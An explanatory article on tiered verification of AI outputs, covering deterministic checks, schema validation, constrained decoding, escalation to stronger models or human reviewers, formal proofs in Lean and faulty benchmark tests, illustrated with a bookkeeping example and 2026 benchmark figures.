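# Tiered verification of AI outputs: automatic checks, escalation and human review

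## What is tiered verification, and why not check every output the same way?

Tiered verification organises the work of an AI system so that each task gets the strongest automatic check available. Code can fully verify some outputs. It can check others only for form, plausible values and agreement with a source document, and the rest need a stronger model or a person. An output that fails its check automatically goes to the next tier. This lets a small, cheap model handle most tasks and reserves stronger models and people for the outputs that need them.

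The three-tier form is a design pattern. No founding paper for it has come to light, and most of its parts are decades old.

### The three tiers

A bookkeeper uses a small language model on a laptop to turn a bank statement of 48 transactions into a table with one row per transaction, showing the date, payee and amount. The bookkeeper also needs the sum of the amounts and needs to know which payments were for the business and which were private.

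Adding the amounts is a *deterministic task*, meaning one where code can either compute the correct output or fully determine whether an output is right or wrong. Code can do the addition, so no model is needed. Sorting the rows by date is also deterministic. Even if a model does the sorting, a few lines of code can fully check the result by confirming that the dates are in order and that the same 48 rows are still there.

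Producing the table is a *structurally verified task*. It needs a model because banks lay out their statements differently, and code can test the result without proving it correct. For example, if the statement shows opening and closing balances, code can check that the amounts in the table add up to the difference between them, but this check won't catch a wrong payee name.

A client who is a photographer pays 240 euros to a camera shop, where they buy equipment and sometimes birthday presents. No simple rule about payees or amounts can determine whether the payment was a business expense. This is a *cloud-escalated task*, one that goes to a stronger remote model. That model may be better at handling questions about tax and photographers, but it has no record of what the client bought, so a person will have to review some of these payments.

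"Cloud-escalated" covers two cases. The camera-shop payment goes to the remote model from the start, because nothing on the laptop could check a local answer. A row of the table goes there only after a failed check. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) makes the same distinction between routers, which pick a model before any model has answered, and cascades, which run the cheap model first and then accept its answer or pass the question on. A routed item always needs a remote call and sends its data off the laptop. An item in a cascade needs that call only when the check fails, but a wrong row that passes the check never reaches the stronger model.

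A system can escalate an output after a check without sharing the original data. *Edge-Cloud Collaborative Speech Emotion Captioning via Token-Level Speculative Decoding in Audio-Language Models* (2026) presents a system that describes the emotion in a voice recording. A model on the device drafts the description and calls a cloud model only when uncertainty is high. The cloud model keeps the drafted words that rank high enough among its own predictions, corrects the others and returns the text. It works from the draft and an abstract representation of the sound, while the raw recording stays on the device.

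In tiered verification, "deterministic" describes a task or its check, but engineers often use the word for a model running at temperature zero. A language model picks each next token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution, and the temperature setting controls how much chance enters the choice. At zero the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer, even if that answer is wrong. A check can be deterministic even when the model's output varies. *BEAVER* (2025), which sets out a method for verifying language models against stated requirements, uses a check that is a deterministic function of the finished response, while the model's probabilities are those of sampling at temperature 1. Conversely, a model with fixed settings can still be an unreliable check. Rajput and colleagues fixed their judging model's version, prompt,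 temperature and random seed, but in their tests on school mathematics problems it accepted between 12% and 55% of the wrong answers, depending on the size of the model that had written them.

### What a check tests, and how it errs

A *structural check* tests the form of an output, for example whether the table parses and whether every row has a date, a payee and a numeric amount. A *semantic check* tests the values, for example whether the dates fall within the statement's period, whether there are 48 rows, and whether each amount appears in the statement. Code can do both. A *model-based check* is a judgement by a model, or a confidence score from one. Despite the name, a structurally verified task normally gets semantic checks too.

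*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a design for document processing in companies, relies heavily on semantic checks. Its software looks for each extracted value in the source document, using exact matches, approximate matches and closeness to the right label. It also checks that an invoice's line items sum to the stated total and that the invoice date precedes the due date. The argument for doing this in code is that a model acting as judge is least reliable on confident, plausible inventions, and that its errors tend to coincide with those of the model it judges. A string comparison doesn't have that tendency, but it can miss an amount copied from the wrong line of an invoice, because that amount does appear in the source.

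Published rankings of checks differ on where to place human review. The ranking closest to the three tiers is a five-level ladder for coding agents (programs in which a model writes and runs software) in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026). From strongest to weakest, its levels are an exact assertion, a rule or schema, delayed evidence from tests and deployment, a model as judge, and human approval, which the paper classes as supervision rather than a check. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) instead treats human inspection as the prime example of "strong" verification. It classes even fast local code execution as "weak", because running code usually certifies only a narrow aspect of an output.

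The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The ladder ranks checks by how objective and repeatable they are, while Kiyani and colleagues rank them by whether they let the user decide if the whole output can be trusted. Both orderings fit the bank statement, where code should re-add the 48 amounts but can't establish what the camera was for.

Whatever its kind, a check can go wrong in two directions. A *false accept* is a wrong output that passes, and a *false alarm* is a correct output that fails. Three rates describe a model together with its check:

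- *q*, the error rate: the share of the first model's outputs that are wrong before any check;
- β, the false-accept rate: the share of wrong outputs that pass the check;
- φ, the false-alarm rate: the share of correct outputs that fail the check.

Suppose the laptop model produces 1,000 rows, with *q* at 5%, β at 20% and φ at 2%. Fifty rows are wrong, and 10 of them pass the check. Of the 950 correct rows, 19 fail. The check therefore stops 59 rows, 40 of which are wrong, and the user receives 941, of which 10 are wrong. A β of 20% means that the check misses a fifth of the errors, not that a fifth of the accepted rows are wrong (here about 1% are).

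The rates also depend on the unit, such as a row or a whole table, so a figure for *q* is nearly useless without its unit. If each row has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, about 38% of 48-row tables contain at least one wrong row.

For a deterministic task, β and φ are both zero if the checking code is correct. Rajput and colleagues include this case as a control in their experiment, using a verifier that compares each answer with the known solution. Kiyani and colleagues use β for the limit on incorrect rejections, which is nearly the reverse of its meaning here.

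### Why one check for everything fails

If a person checks every output, the model saves little work. At ten seconds a row, a reviewer needs eight minutes for a statement of 48 transactions, and about 67 hours a month for 500 such statements. Kiyani and colleagues start from the problem that careful inspection earns the most trust but takes too many resources to apply at every step, so a system has to choose where to use it.

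Checking only the format takes little effort, but it fails in a different way, by passing well-formed outputs whose content is wrong. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) screened eight models for a study of AI systems that audit one another. Each model had to answer in a forced schema, a fixed structure that the software imposes on the output. Seven of the eight kept to the schema in every trial. The study then gave those seven defective cases, with 300 calls per model, and counted how often each model escalated. Three of them never did. A format check would have passed all of their records, which were complete and fluent and included remarks that the documents and logs showed no irregularities.

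The researchers had set the difficulty of the cases to suit two other models, and even those two escalated in only 17.1% and 12.5% of calls. The three models' zeros therefore don't measure how good they are at auditing in general. The narrower lesson for the bank statement is that a record can satisfy its schema perfectly and still have the wrong content.

The third uniform policy is to send everything to a strong remote model. This means paying the remote model's price even for the easy rows, sending the whole statement off the laptop, and using a model for addition that code does perfectly. The strong model's outputs also go unchecked unless something else checks them.

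### Where the parts come from

The oldest related method is the batch control total, from clerical data processing. A clerk added up the amounts on a bundle of paper vouchers before anyone keyed them in, and the machine added up the amounts it received. If the sums differed, the batch went back. This checked the whole bundle without a second reading, but it missed wrong names and errors that cancelled each other out. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* uses the same method in its invoice test.

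The idea that a machine may decline to answer comes from pattern recognition. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked it out in 1957 for machines that read characters on cheques and other business documents, in a paper that Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints. Chow's machine could either name a character or reject the item. Suppose a correct reading has a loss of zero, a rejection has a loss of *R*, and a misreading has a larger loss, *M*. If the most likely character has probability *p* of being right, accepting it has an average loss of (1 − *p*) × *M*, and rejecting it has a loss of *R*. The machine should therefore accept only when *p* is at least 1 − *R*/*M*. If a misreading is ten times as bad as a rejection, this threshold is 0.9.

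Chow expected *M* to be much larger than *R* because undetected errors were the most serious concern in such a system. The weak point is *p*, which the machine can calculate only from good statistics on how printing deteriorates and how noisy the reader is. Chow admitted that these are hard to get. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow later showed that in an optimum system the rejection rates at different thresholds determine the error rate. That result also requires correct probabilities, which a language model's confidence score does not provide by default.

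The second attempt came from software engineering. *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) dates the recovery block to a 1975 paper. According to Randell's *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (in the 1978 reprint), it was meant to cope with design errors that remain in the software as well as occasional hardware malfunctions. *Backward error recovery*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the structure in four lines: ensure *T*, by *P*, else by *Q*, else error. The program runs the primary routine *P* and applies the acceptance test *T* to the result. If the result passes, the program moves on. If it fails, the program restores the variables that *P* changed, runs the alternate routine *Q*, and applies the same test. When no alternates remain, the block reports an error.

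A tiered system does nearly the same with a row that fails its check. Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA, lists the assumptions behind this approach, including that the acceptance test recognises errors and that the alternates are independent of each other and of the test. Independence was his main worry. He also warned that a faulty design can produce "plausible but subtly misleading results", a description that also fits language-model errors. Avižienis adds a limitation that still applies. An acceptance test has to be specific to each service, whereas the outputs of several versions of a program can be compared with one general procedure. For example, someone has to write a balance test for bank statements, and that test can't be used for medical letters.

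In a recovery block, the alternate could be a simpler routine that gave a less desirable but acceptable result. In language-model cascades, by contrast, the fallback is the better, more expensive model. An early example is *FrugalGPT* (2023), in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou queried commercial models in sequence and used a small scoring model to determine whether each answer was good enough to stop there.

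A cascade of this kind does not guarantee quality. Rajput and colleagues contrast it with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and a large one checks them against its own probability distribution. Standard speculative decoding provably produces outputs with the same distribution as the large model alone. The judge in a cascade has no such distribution to compare against, so it must assess whether a claim is true, and it sometimes accepts false claims and rejects true ones. Tiered verification keeps the cascade's sequence of models but, wherever code can test an output, uses the test result to decide whether to escalate.

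## How can tasks be sorted by how well their outputs can be checked?

A system can escalate based on a test result only if someone has already worked out which tests the task allows. Most of this can be worked out by asking seven questions in order. The first four are for finding the strongest available check, and the last three are for deciding how far to rely on it.

1. Can code compute the answer? If so, the task is deterministic and needs no model. Converting "14 March 2026" to 2026-03-14 is an example.
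2. If not, can code decide whether a given answer is right? A rota for 20 nurses may be hard to find, but a short program can confirm that every shift has a nurse and that nobody works two shifts in a row. This task is deterministic too, even if a model writes the rota.
3. If not, which conditions does every correct answer meet, and what share of the likely errors would break them?
4. Does an independent source exist to compare the answer with? For an invoice, a purchase order can serve. A second reading of the same blurred scan is a weak substitute, because the blur can mislead both readings.
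5. What does a wrong output cost?
6. Can someone undo it? A bookkeeper can correct a draft ledger, but a bank transfer may be gone for good.
7. May the data leave the device? If not, a failed item has to go to a larger local model or to a person.

The third question takes the most work, and it is easier to answer from a list of errors than from a list of checks. Suppose the bookkeeper with the bank statements collects 40 past errors: 18 wrong amounts, 12 wrong payees, 6 wrong dates and 4 missing rows. Comparing the amounts with the opening and closing balances catches the wrong amounts and the missing rows, as long as errors in the same statement don't cancel out. A date-range test catches, say, two of the wrong dates. The checks therefore miss 16 of the 40 errors, including every wrong payee, so β is 40%. More tests on the amounts would not catch the wrong payees, but comparing payee names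 with the statement's text might.

A task is structurally verified if the checks catch most of the likely errors, and cloud-escalated if they catch almost none, even if code can run many checks. The threshold between the two depends on the answers to questions 5 and 6.

### Sound and complete checks

A check is *sound* if it passes only correct outputs, and *complete* if it passes every correct output. A sound check has a β of zero and a complete one has a φ of zero. But a rate of zero doesn't prove that a check is sound or complete, because both rates depend on which model produced the outputs. A check can go a month without a false accept and still be unsound, if the model hasn't yet made an error that the check would miss.

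A check can be made sound by rejecting every output or complete by accepting every output, but only a deterministic task has a check that is both.

The necessary conditions in question 3 give checks that are, in principle, complete but unsound. The amounts in every correct table add up to the change in the balance, but so do the amounts in some wrong tables. In practice, these checks are usually not complete either. A correct table fails the balance test if the bank lists a pending payment but leaves it out of the closing balance. Like most practical checks, searching the source for each amount is neither complete nor sound, because it rejects 1240.00 if the statement prints 1.240,00 and accepts an amount from the wrong line.

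If an output has to pass several checks, the set is sound if at least one check is sound, but complete only if every check is complete. Adding a check therefore never raises β or lowers φ.

### Eight tasks sorted

| Task | What code can establish | What stays open | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date conversion | The answer itself | Whether 03/04/2026 means March or April, if the source doesn't say | Deterministic |
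| Rota under fixed rules | Whether the rota meets every rule | Whether the rules are the right ones | Deterministic |
| Formal proof | Whether the proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the statement says what its author meant | Deterministic for the proof; a person for the statement |
| Invoice extraction | Fields present, totals agree, values occur in the source | A real value from the wrong line | Structurally verified |
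| Code with tests | It runs and passes the tests | Behaviour that the tests don't cover | Structurally verified |
| Ticket classification | The label is on the list | Whether it is the right label | Cloud-escalated, unless errors are cheap |
| Summarising | Length; names and figures occur in the source | Omissions, wrong emphasis, wrong links between facts | Cloud-escalated |
| Legal interpretation | The cited clauses exist and the quotations match | Whether the reading is right | Cloud-escalated, then a person |

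Ticket classification is harder to check than it looks. Schema enforcement can guarantee that the output is a one-word label from a short list, but not that the label is correct. A company may still keep the task on a small local model if a wrong label only means that a colleague forwards the ticket.

The subject area is a poor guide to the tier. Mathematics, for example, occurs in all three tiers. Code can compute a sum or check a formal proof, but a research proof written in ordinary prose is harder to check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the ten research-level problems the company attempted differed from short-answer mathematics because each needed a long argument in a specialised field, and the argument was hard to verify without expert review.

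### Splitting a task into parts

A task that looks uncheckable as a whole often has parts that code can check or compute. Take the request "read this invoice and prepare the booking". Field by field, it comes apart like this:

- Line totals and tax: the model reads the quantities, prices and tax rate, and code does the multiplication, which is deterministic.
- Due date: the model reads the invoice date and the words "30 days net", and code adds the days.
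- Supplier name: the model reads the tax number, and code looks up the name in the company's register.
- Invoice number and quantities: these stay structurally verified. Code can search for them in the source and compare the quantities with the purchase order.
- Cost account: whether a lamp is office equipment or stock for resale is a judgement, so this field is cloud-escalated.

Only the last field needs the stronger model, which can often decide it from the line description alone, so the rest of the invoice stays on the device. Splitting the task removes calculation errors but not reading errors. If the model reads "30 days" as "80 days", the code will add 80 days without raising an error. A check on the whole document also helps, because five fields can each be valid and still come from two different invoices.

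The same method works for text that only an expert can judge. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026) describes a customer with 150 modules of COBOL, an old business programming language. An agent wrote more than 2,500 words of documentation for one module in five minutes. The customer's experts skimmed the first lines and thought it looked good. The article advises giving experts a list of the business rules that the agent extracted and having them confirm or correct each one. This takes the same time as reading the document and records a judgement on every rule. Automated tests can do part of this work by checking the documented behaviour against the old system.

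A rule that the agent missed won't be on the list of extracted rules for the expert to confirm. Microsoft therefore uses code to check, before the expert's review, that the documentation covers the whole codebase and refers to nothing outside it. This check finds a missing component more easily than a missing rule inside a component that the documentation mentions.

### What a formal proof certifies

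Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so exactly that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. Its creator, de Moura, points out in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that Lean rejects an incorrect proof immediately and has several independent kernels. A bug in one kernel would have to recur in the others for a false proof to pass them all. This is about as close as software comes to a sound check that a formal statement has been proved.

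On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have formal proofs in Lean. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

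A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, which cites Retraction Watch. The sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae credits outside experts. The withdrawals don't show how much Lean reduces errors, since that would require separate error counts for the formalised and unformalised results.

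OpenAI's release combined two tiers of results, those formalised in Lean and those that were not. Lean's kernel checks the proof of a formalised result, so a reader can concentrate on the statement, whereas an expert has to follow the whole argument of an unformalised one. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

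Even when a result has been formalised, a person still has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses to check that they express the intended claim. A theorem about every whole number that is both even and odd is true whatever it concludes, because no such number exists, and Lean will accept a proof of it. A mistake in a definition can make a serious theorem trivially true in the same way. The statement and definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, but checking them requires someone who knows both Lean and the subject.

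A second gap lies between the formal proof and the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate it with the school-level theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a written proof that wrongly factorises the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² (at *x* = 0 the polynomial is 1, but this product is −1) and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT found the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted, even though the written proof it had been asked to translate was wrong.

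This happens because the model keeps revising its Lean code until the code proves the formal statement, and nothing in that loop tests whether the steps match those on paper. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch there. One lemma in the written paper bounds the derivatives of a function by those of its input up to four orders higher. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to five orders higher, so it doesn't establish the lemma as printed.

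Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, while OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The mismatch between the written proof and the Lean code therefore hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a good deal to a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation into Lean is in general harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops), which no algorithm can solve for every program. That result covers all possible texts and doesn't prevent an expert from settling what one particular lemma means.

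A Lean proof also does not show that a result is new. Before the October release, OpenAI had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which the model formalised all ten arguments. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

Formalisation used to be too laborious for most research. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, guesses that formalising the 166-page paper by hand would take 132,800 person-hours, against the 17 hours that OpenAI's system needed. Even if that guess is ten times too high, the ratio is nearly 800 to one. When formalisation is this fast, a written proof can move from the expert tier to the deterministic tier, though a person still has to read the statement being proved.

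### When tests reject correct code

A test suite also returns a pass or fail, but it can be much less complete than a proof checker. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems for measuring how well models write software. Each comes from a bug report or feature request in an open-source Python project. The model sees the report and the code but not the tests. It succeeds if the tests that failed before its change now pass and the older tests still pass. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

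OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found material faults in the tests or description of about 82 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one implementation. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that weren't in the description, and another 5.1% had other faults.

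One of the problems is to make a diagram tool show Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that names the function differently crashes before any test runs. In another problem, the tests cover all three separate issues that the original fix dealt with, but the description given to the model covers only one.

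The 59.4% figure is a share of problems, not of correct outputs, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. OpenAI also chose problems that its model often failed, where faulty tests should be most common. The 82 problems counted are about 16% of the full set of 500, which is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362. The audit also gives little information about β, since auditing failures is a poor way to find wrong code that passes.

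Passing results could be misleading for a different reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes, so its success depended partly on memory.

OpenAI concludes that perfect tests would ignore unimportant implementation details and resist shortcuts, so they would be both complete and sound. This is hard to achieve even with expert reviewers. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

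In a tiered system, a test of this kind also wastes the escalation. When a correct program fails because of a function name, the system sends the task to a stronger model, whose correct program is likely to fail for the same reason. When both models fail the same test, the test itself is worth checking.

### Other layered schemes, and the question of stakes

Microsoft also sets out two ladders of checks, one for documenting old software and one for generating new code. For each level, it lists who performs the check, what it costs to build and what it proves. The code ladder starts with whether the program compiles, continues through security scans, unit tests and comparisons on representative data, and ends with running the new program alongside the old one on live traffic. Code performs the bottom check and most of the top one, so knowing that a check runs deterministically reveals little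 about how much it proves.

These ladders rank the checks for one task, whereas the three tiers sort tasks by the best check available. A ladder is a way of answering question 3, so the two can be used together. The documentation ladder puts expert review in the middle, below production traces and continuous monitoring, whereas one of the earlier rankings puts human review at the bottom and the other puts it at the top. Anyone borrowing a published ranking should therefore first find out whether it orders checks by repeatability, cost or how much of the output they cover.

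All of these schemes have a problem if they also decide how much care a task gets, because they don't account for how much harm an error would do. Sorting tasks by checkability alone gives suggested titles for an internal newsletter more attention than a payment to a supplier. The titles are impossible to verify, but a bad one does no harm, so sending them to an expensive model wastes money. The supplier's account number is easy to test for form, and its check digits catch most typing errors, but they don't catch a valid number that belongs to another company, and the payment may be irreversible.

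Chow's rule for character-reading machines separates how checkable an output is from how bad an error would be. The rule accepts a reading only if its chance of being right meets a threshold, which is 0.9 when a misreading is ten times as bad as a rejection and 0.999 when it is a thousand times as bad. An output with a 95% chance of being right passes the first threshold and fails the second, although it is equally checkable in both cases.

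The tier should record only what kind of check exists, and each task should carry a separate note of how serious an error would be and whether anyone can undo it. A payment can then be held for a second confirmation even after it has passed every automatic check. A single ladder is easy to follow, and difficulty of checking often matches the seriousness of an error, as it does for legal advice. But the account number example shows that the two can differ in ordinary tasks where an error is serious.

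The name "cloud-escalated" introduces a third consideration, where the data may go. A hospital letter may be too hard for the local model and also barred from leaving the building. It belongs in the same tier as the camera-shop payment, but it has to be escalated to a larger model on the hospital's own servers or to a member of staff.

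## What does checking the format of an output guarantee?

For a structurally verified task, the easiest check is whether the output has the right form. Software usually exchanges such outputs as JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. JSON Schema is a standard notation for specifying which fields a JSON object must have and what each may contain. The next program can read any output that passes the schema, but the values may still be wrong. In a 2026 benchmark, a model whose JSON was almost always valid got about a sixth of the values wrong.

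### A schema for one transaction

A schema for one row of the bookkeeper's table could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "date":    {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$"},
    "payee":   {"type": "string"},
    "amount":  {"type": "number"},
    "purpose": {"enum": ["business", "private"]}
  },
  "required": ["date", "payee", "amount", "purpose"],
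  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

`type` sets the kind of value, `enum` lists the allowed values, and `required` names the fields that must be present. `pattern` gives the format a string must match, here four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens. The last line forbids extra fields.

A validator is a program that compares an output with a schema. With this schema, it rejects a row that has no payee, gives the amount as "240 euros" or labels the purpose "personal". It accepts the date 2026-99-99, because the pattern only checks for digits, and an empty text as the payee. It also accepts the amount 1.240, which means 1.24 in JSON even if the bank used the dot to separate thousands and meant 1,240 euros. A stricter pattern would catch the impossible date and a minimum length would catch the empty payee, but the schema can't catch the wrong amount, because 1.24 euros is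 a possible payment.

### Constrained decoding, step by step

A system can run the validator after the model has finished and ask again if the output fails. Alternatively, it can enforce the schema while the model is writing, which is known as constrained decoding:

1. Before the model starts, software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines what may follow any given beginning of an output.
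2. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, as it always does.
3. The decoder, the software that picks the tokens, masks every token that would break the grammar by setting its probability to zero.
4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and samples a token from them.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the object is complete.

Suppose the model is filling in the `purpose` field for the camera-shop payment and gives "business" a probability of 50%, "private" 20% and "unknown" 30% (treating each word as one token). The schema doesn't allow "unknown", so the decoder masks it. "Business" rises to 50/70, or about 71%, and "private" to 29%. The output will be valid, but it will no longer show that the model was unsure.

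*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva et al., 2026) proves that masking can't make a correct answer less likely if the schema allows that answer. At each step, the decoder divides the probability of an allowed token by *Z*, the total probability of all allowed tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so masking divides the correct answer's original probability by the product of the *Z*s, none of which is greater than 1. If the schema excludes the correct answer, its probability drops to zero, as it does for "unknown" here.

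Masking can still change how likely the valid answers are relative to each other. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, point out that the decoder removes tokens that would immediately break the grammar, without considering where the remaining ones lead. Suppose a field allows only "cash" and "card payment". Without masking, the model starts with "cash" or "card" 50% of the time each, and follows "card" with "refund" 90% of the time and "payment" 10% of the time. "Cash" is therefore ten times as likely as "card payment" (50% against 5%). With masking, "payment" is the only word that may follow "card", so the two answers become equally likely. Existing methods can only approximate the original ratio, because exact sampling takes too much computation.

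### What each method leaves open

Constrained decoding guarantees a valid output as long as the model finishes and the decoder supports every feature of the schema. Validation stops every invalid output, but the model may never produce a valid one. A case study of a constrained decoding vendor, published by JSON Schema, describes retrying as expensive, slow and unreliable, but *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that validating and retrying can handle more real-world schemas than constrained decoding alone. A system can also do both, since validating a constrained output takes almost no compute.

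Truncation is one reason to parse the output even when a grammar constrains it. If the model reaches its length limit in row 31 of 48, the grammar has allowed every token so far, but parsing will fail because the closing brackets are missing. But if the model writes each row as a separate object, the first 30 rows parse normally, and the missing rows can be detected only by counting.

*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) notes that decoders also differ in the schema features they support. A decoder that silently ignored a schema's `pattern` constraint, for example, would let the model write dates in any form. The company .txt advertises that the decoder it sells either supports a feature correctly or reports that it doesn't.

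Even a provider's own format enforcement can let invalid outputs through. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested this enforcement with three models on meeting transcripts. With enforcement on, the share of valid outputs rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. The benchmark capped outputs at 2,048 tokens, so truncation may explain some of the invalid outputs.

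### Missing data and empty lists

The `purpose` field above forces a choice between two answers when the true answer may be "unknown". The `payee` field has a similar problem, because if the bank didn't print a name, the model has to write some text anyway. Allowing `null`, JSON's marker for "no value", solves both:

```json
"payee":   {"type": ["string", "null"]},
"purpose": {"enum": ["business", "private", null]}
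```

Both fields should stay in the `required` list, so that the model has to write `null` instead of leaving a field out. The prompt should explain when to use `null`. Code can then find the nulls and send those rows to a stronger model or a person. The model may still guess, so a table without nulls doesn't prove that the statement contained every value. A `null` also doesn't show whether the bank left out a name or the model couldn't read it. A separate status field can record which of these happened.

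Lists have the same problem. An empty list of transactions is valid unless the schema sets a minimum length, and it is correct for an account nobody used that month. Requiring at least one entry would make a constrained model invent a transaction for that account.

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a system that used a single prompt to turn logs of industrial shifts into summaries for the next crew. Every output was valid JSON, but none had content in all the required sections. Sections that were present in one summary were missing or empty in the next, and a reader couldn't tell whether the shift had been quiet or the model had left something out.

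The engineers traced every field of the summary back to its source. More than half were exact copies of values in the log, such as timestamps and severity levels, so the engineers had code copy them. The model made only the judgements, such as which section a record belonged in, and code matched each judgement to its record by ID. This raised the share of summaries with complete sections from 0% to 47% on 15 synthetic logs.

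All the remaining failures came from shifts in which the operator had logged no system conditions. The engineers had the code write an entry recording what it had examined and that it had found nothing. The share rose to 73% and then to 100%. This figure measures only whether the sections were present and filled, not whether the model had classified the records correctly. Real logs may also be messier than synthetic ones.

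### How many valid outputs are correct?

Three benchmarks from 2026 measured validity and correctness separately.

Singh and colleagues had 21 models fill in schemas from 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 scanned documents and 115 meetings. The models received the documents and meetings as text, so errors in reading images or recognising speech didn't affect the scores. A value counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, and an invalid output scored zero. The company behind the benchmark included its own model, which didn't come first on any of the three sources.

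Tenckhoff and colleagues tested 22 open models, with GPT-4o for comparison, on 995 office emails such as sick notes and equipment requests. GPT-4o wrote the emails from known records, and people checked them. The researchers compared five ways of asking for JSON. Two of these included the schema and an example in the prompt, and differed only in whether the software also enforced the schema.

Shapiro and colleagues connected one model, GPT-4o mini, to the same schemas in six ways, five with a Python framework and one without. They ran it 5,400 times on 300 distinct cases from five business tasks, including invoice extraction, database queries and questions about company policy.

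| Test | Valid outputs | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, text, GPT-5.4 | 99.97% | 82.5% of values; 48.6% of whole records |
| Same, text, GLM-4.7 (most accurate) | 97.2% | 83.0% of values; 52.6% of whole records |
| Same, scanned documents, Gemma 4 31B (most accurate) | 99.5% | 67.2% of values; 11.3% of whole records |
| Same, meetings, Gemini 2.5 Flash (most accurate) | 86.0% | 23.7% of values; under 1% of whole records |
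| Tenckhoff and colleagues, schema in the prompt | About 93% without outright failure | About a third of whole outputs |
| Same, schema also enforced | 99.9% without outright failure | About a third of whole outputs |
| Shapiro and colleagues, all six implementations | 68.4% | Mean task score 0.638 out of 1 |

A schema catches few errors once a model has learned to follow it, as GPT-5.4's text result shows. More than half of its records contained at least one wrong value, but almost none were invalid under the schema. As a check on whole records, the schema therefore had a false-accept rate β of more than 99%. For one meeting about a product for people aged 15 to 35, a model gave the target age as "25 to 35", an error that no format check could catch.

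The scoring makes the outputs look somewhat worse than they are. It counts "United States" as wrong if the reference is "American", and it marks down lists that have the right items in a different order. The researchers also estimate that about 3% of the text records have errors in their reference answers. But GPT-5.4 reached only 88.7% on a softer score that gives credit for partly matching text, so strict matching doesn't account for the whole gap.

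In the email benchmark, enforcing the schema cut outright failures from 1,597 to 18 and missing fields or values from 2,879 to 1,169, but wrong values and extra fields rose from 14,171 to 20,652. Part of this rise occurred because an output that fails outright has no values to count as wrong. However, fully correct outputs also fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646.

The effect of enforcing the format depended on the model. Among the DeepSeek-R1 models, enforcement reduced the number of outputs with errors for the smallest model but increased it by 2% to 13% for the five larger ones. For GPT-4o, the number rose from 473 to 555 out of 995. Enforcement seems to help most when a model struggles with the format, and it may not help a stronger model at all.

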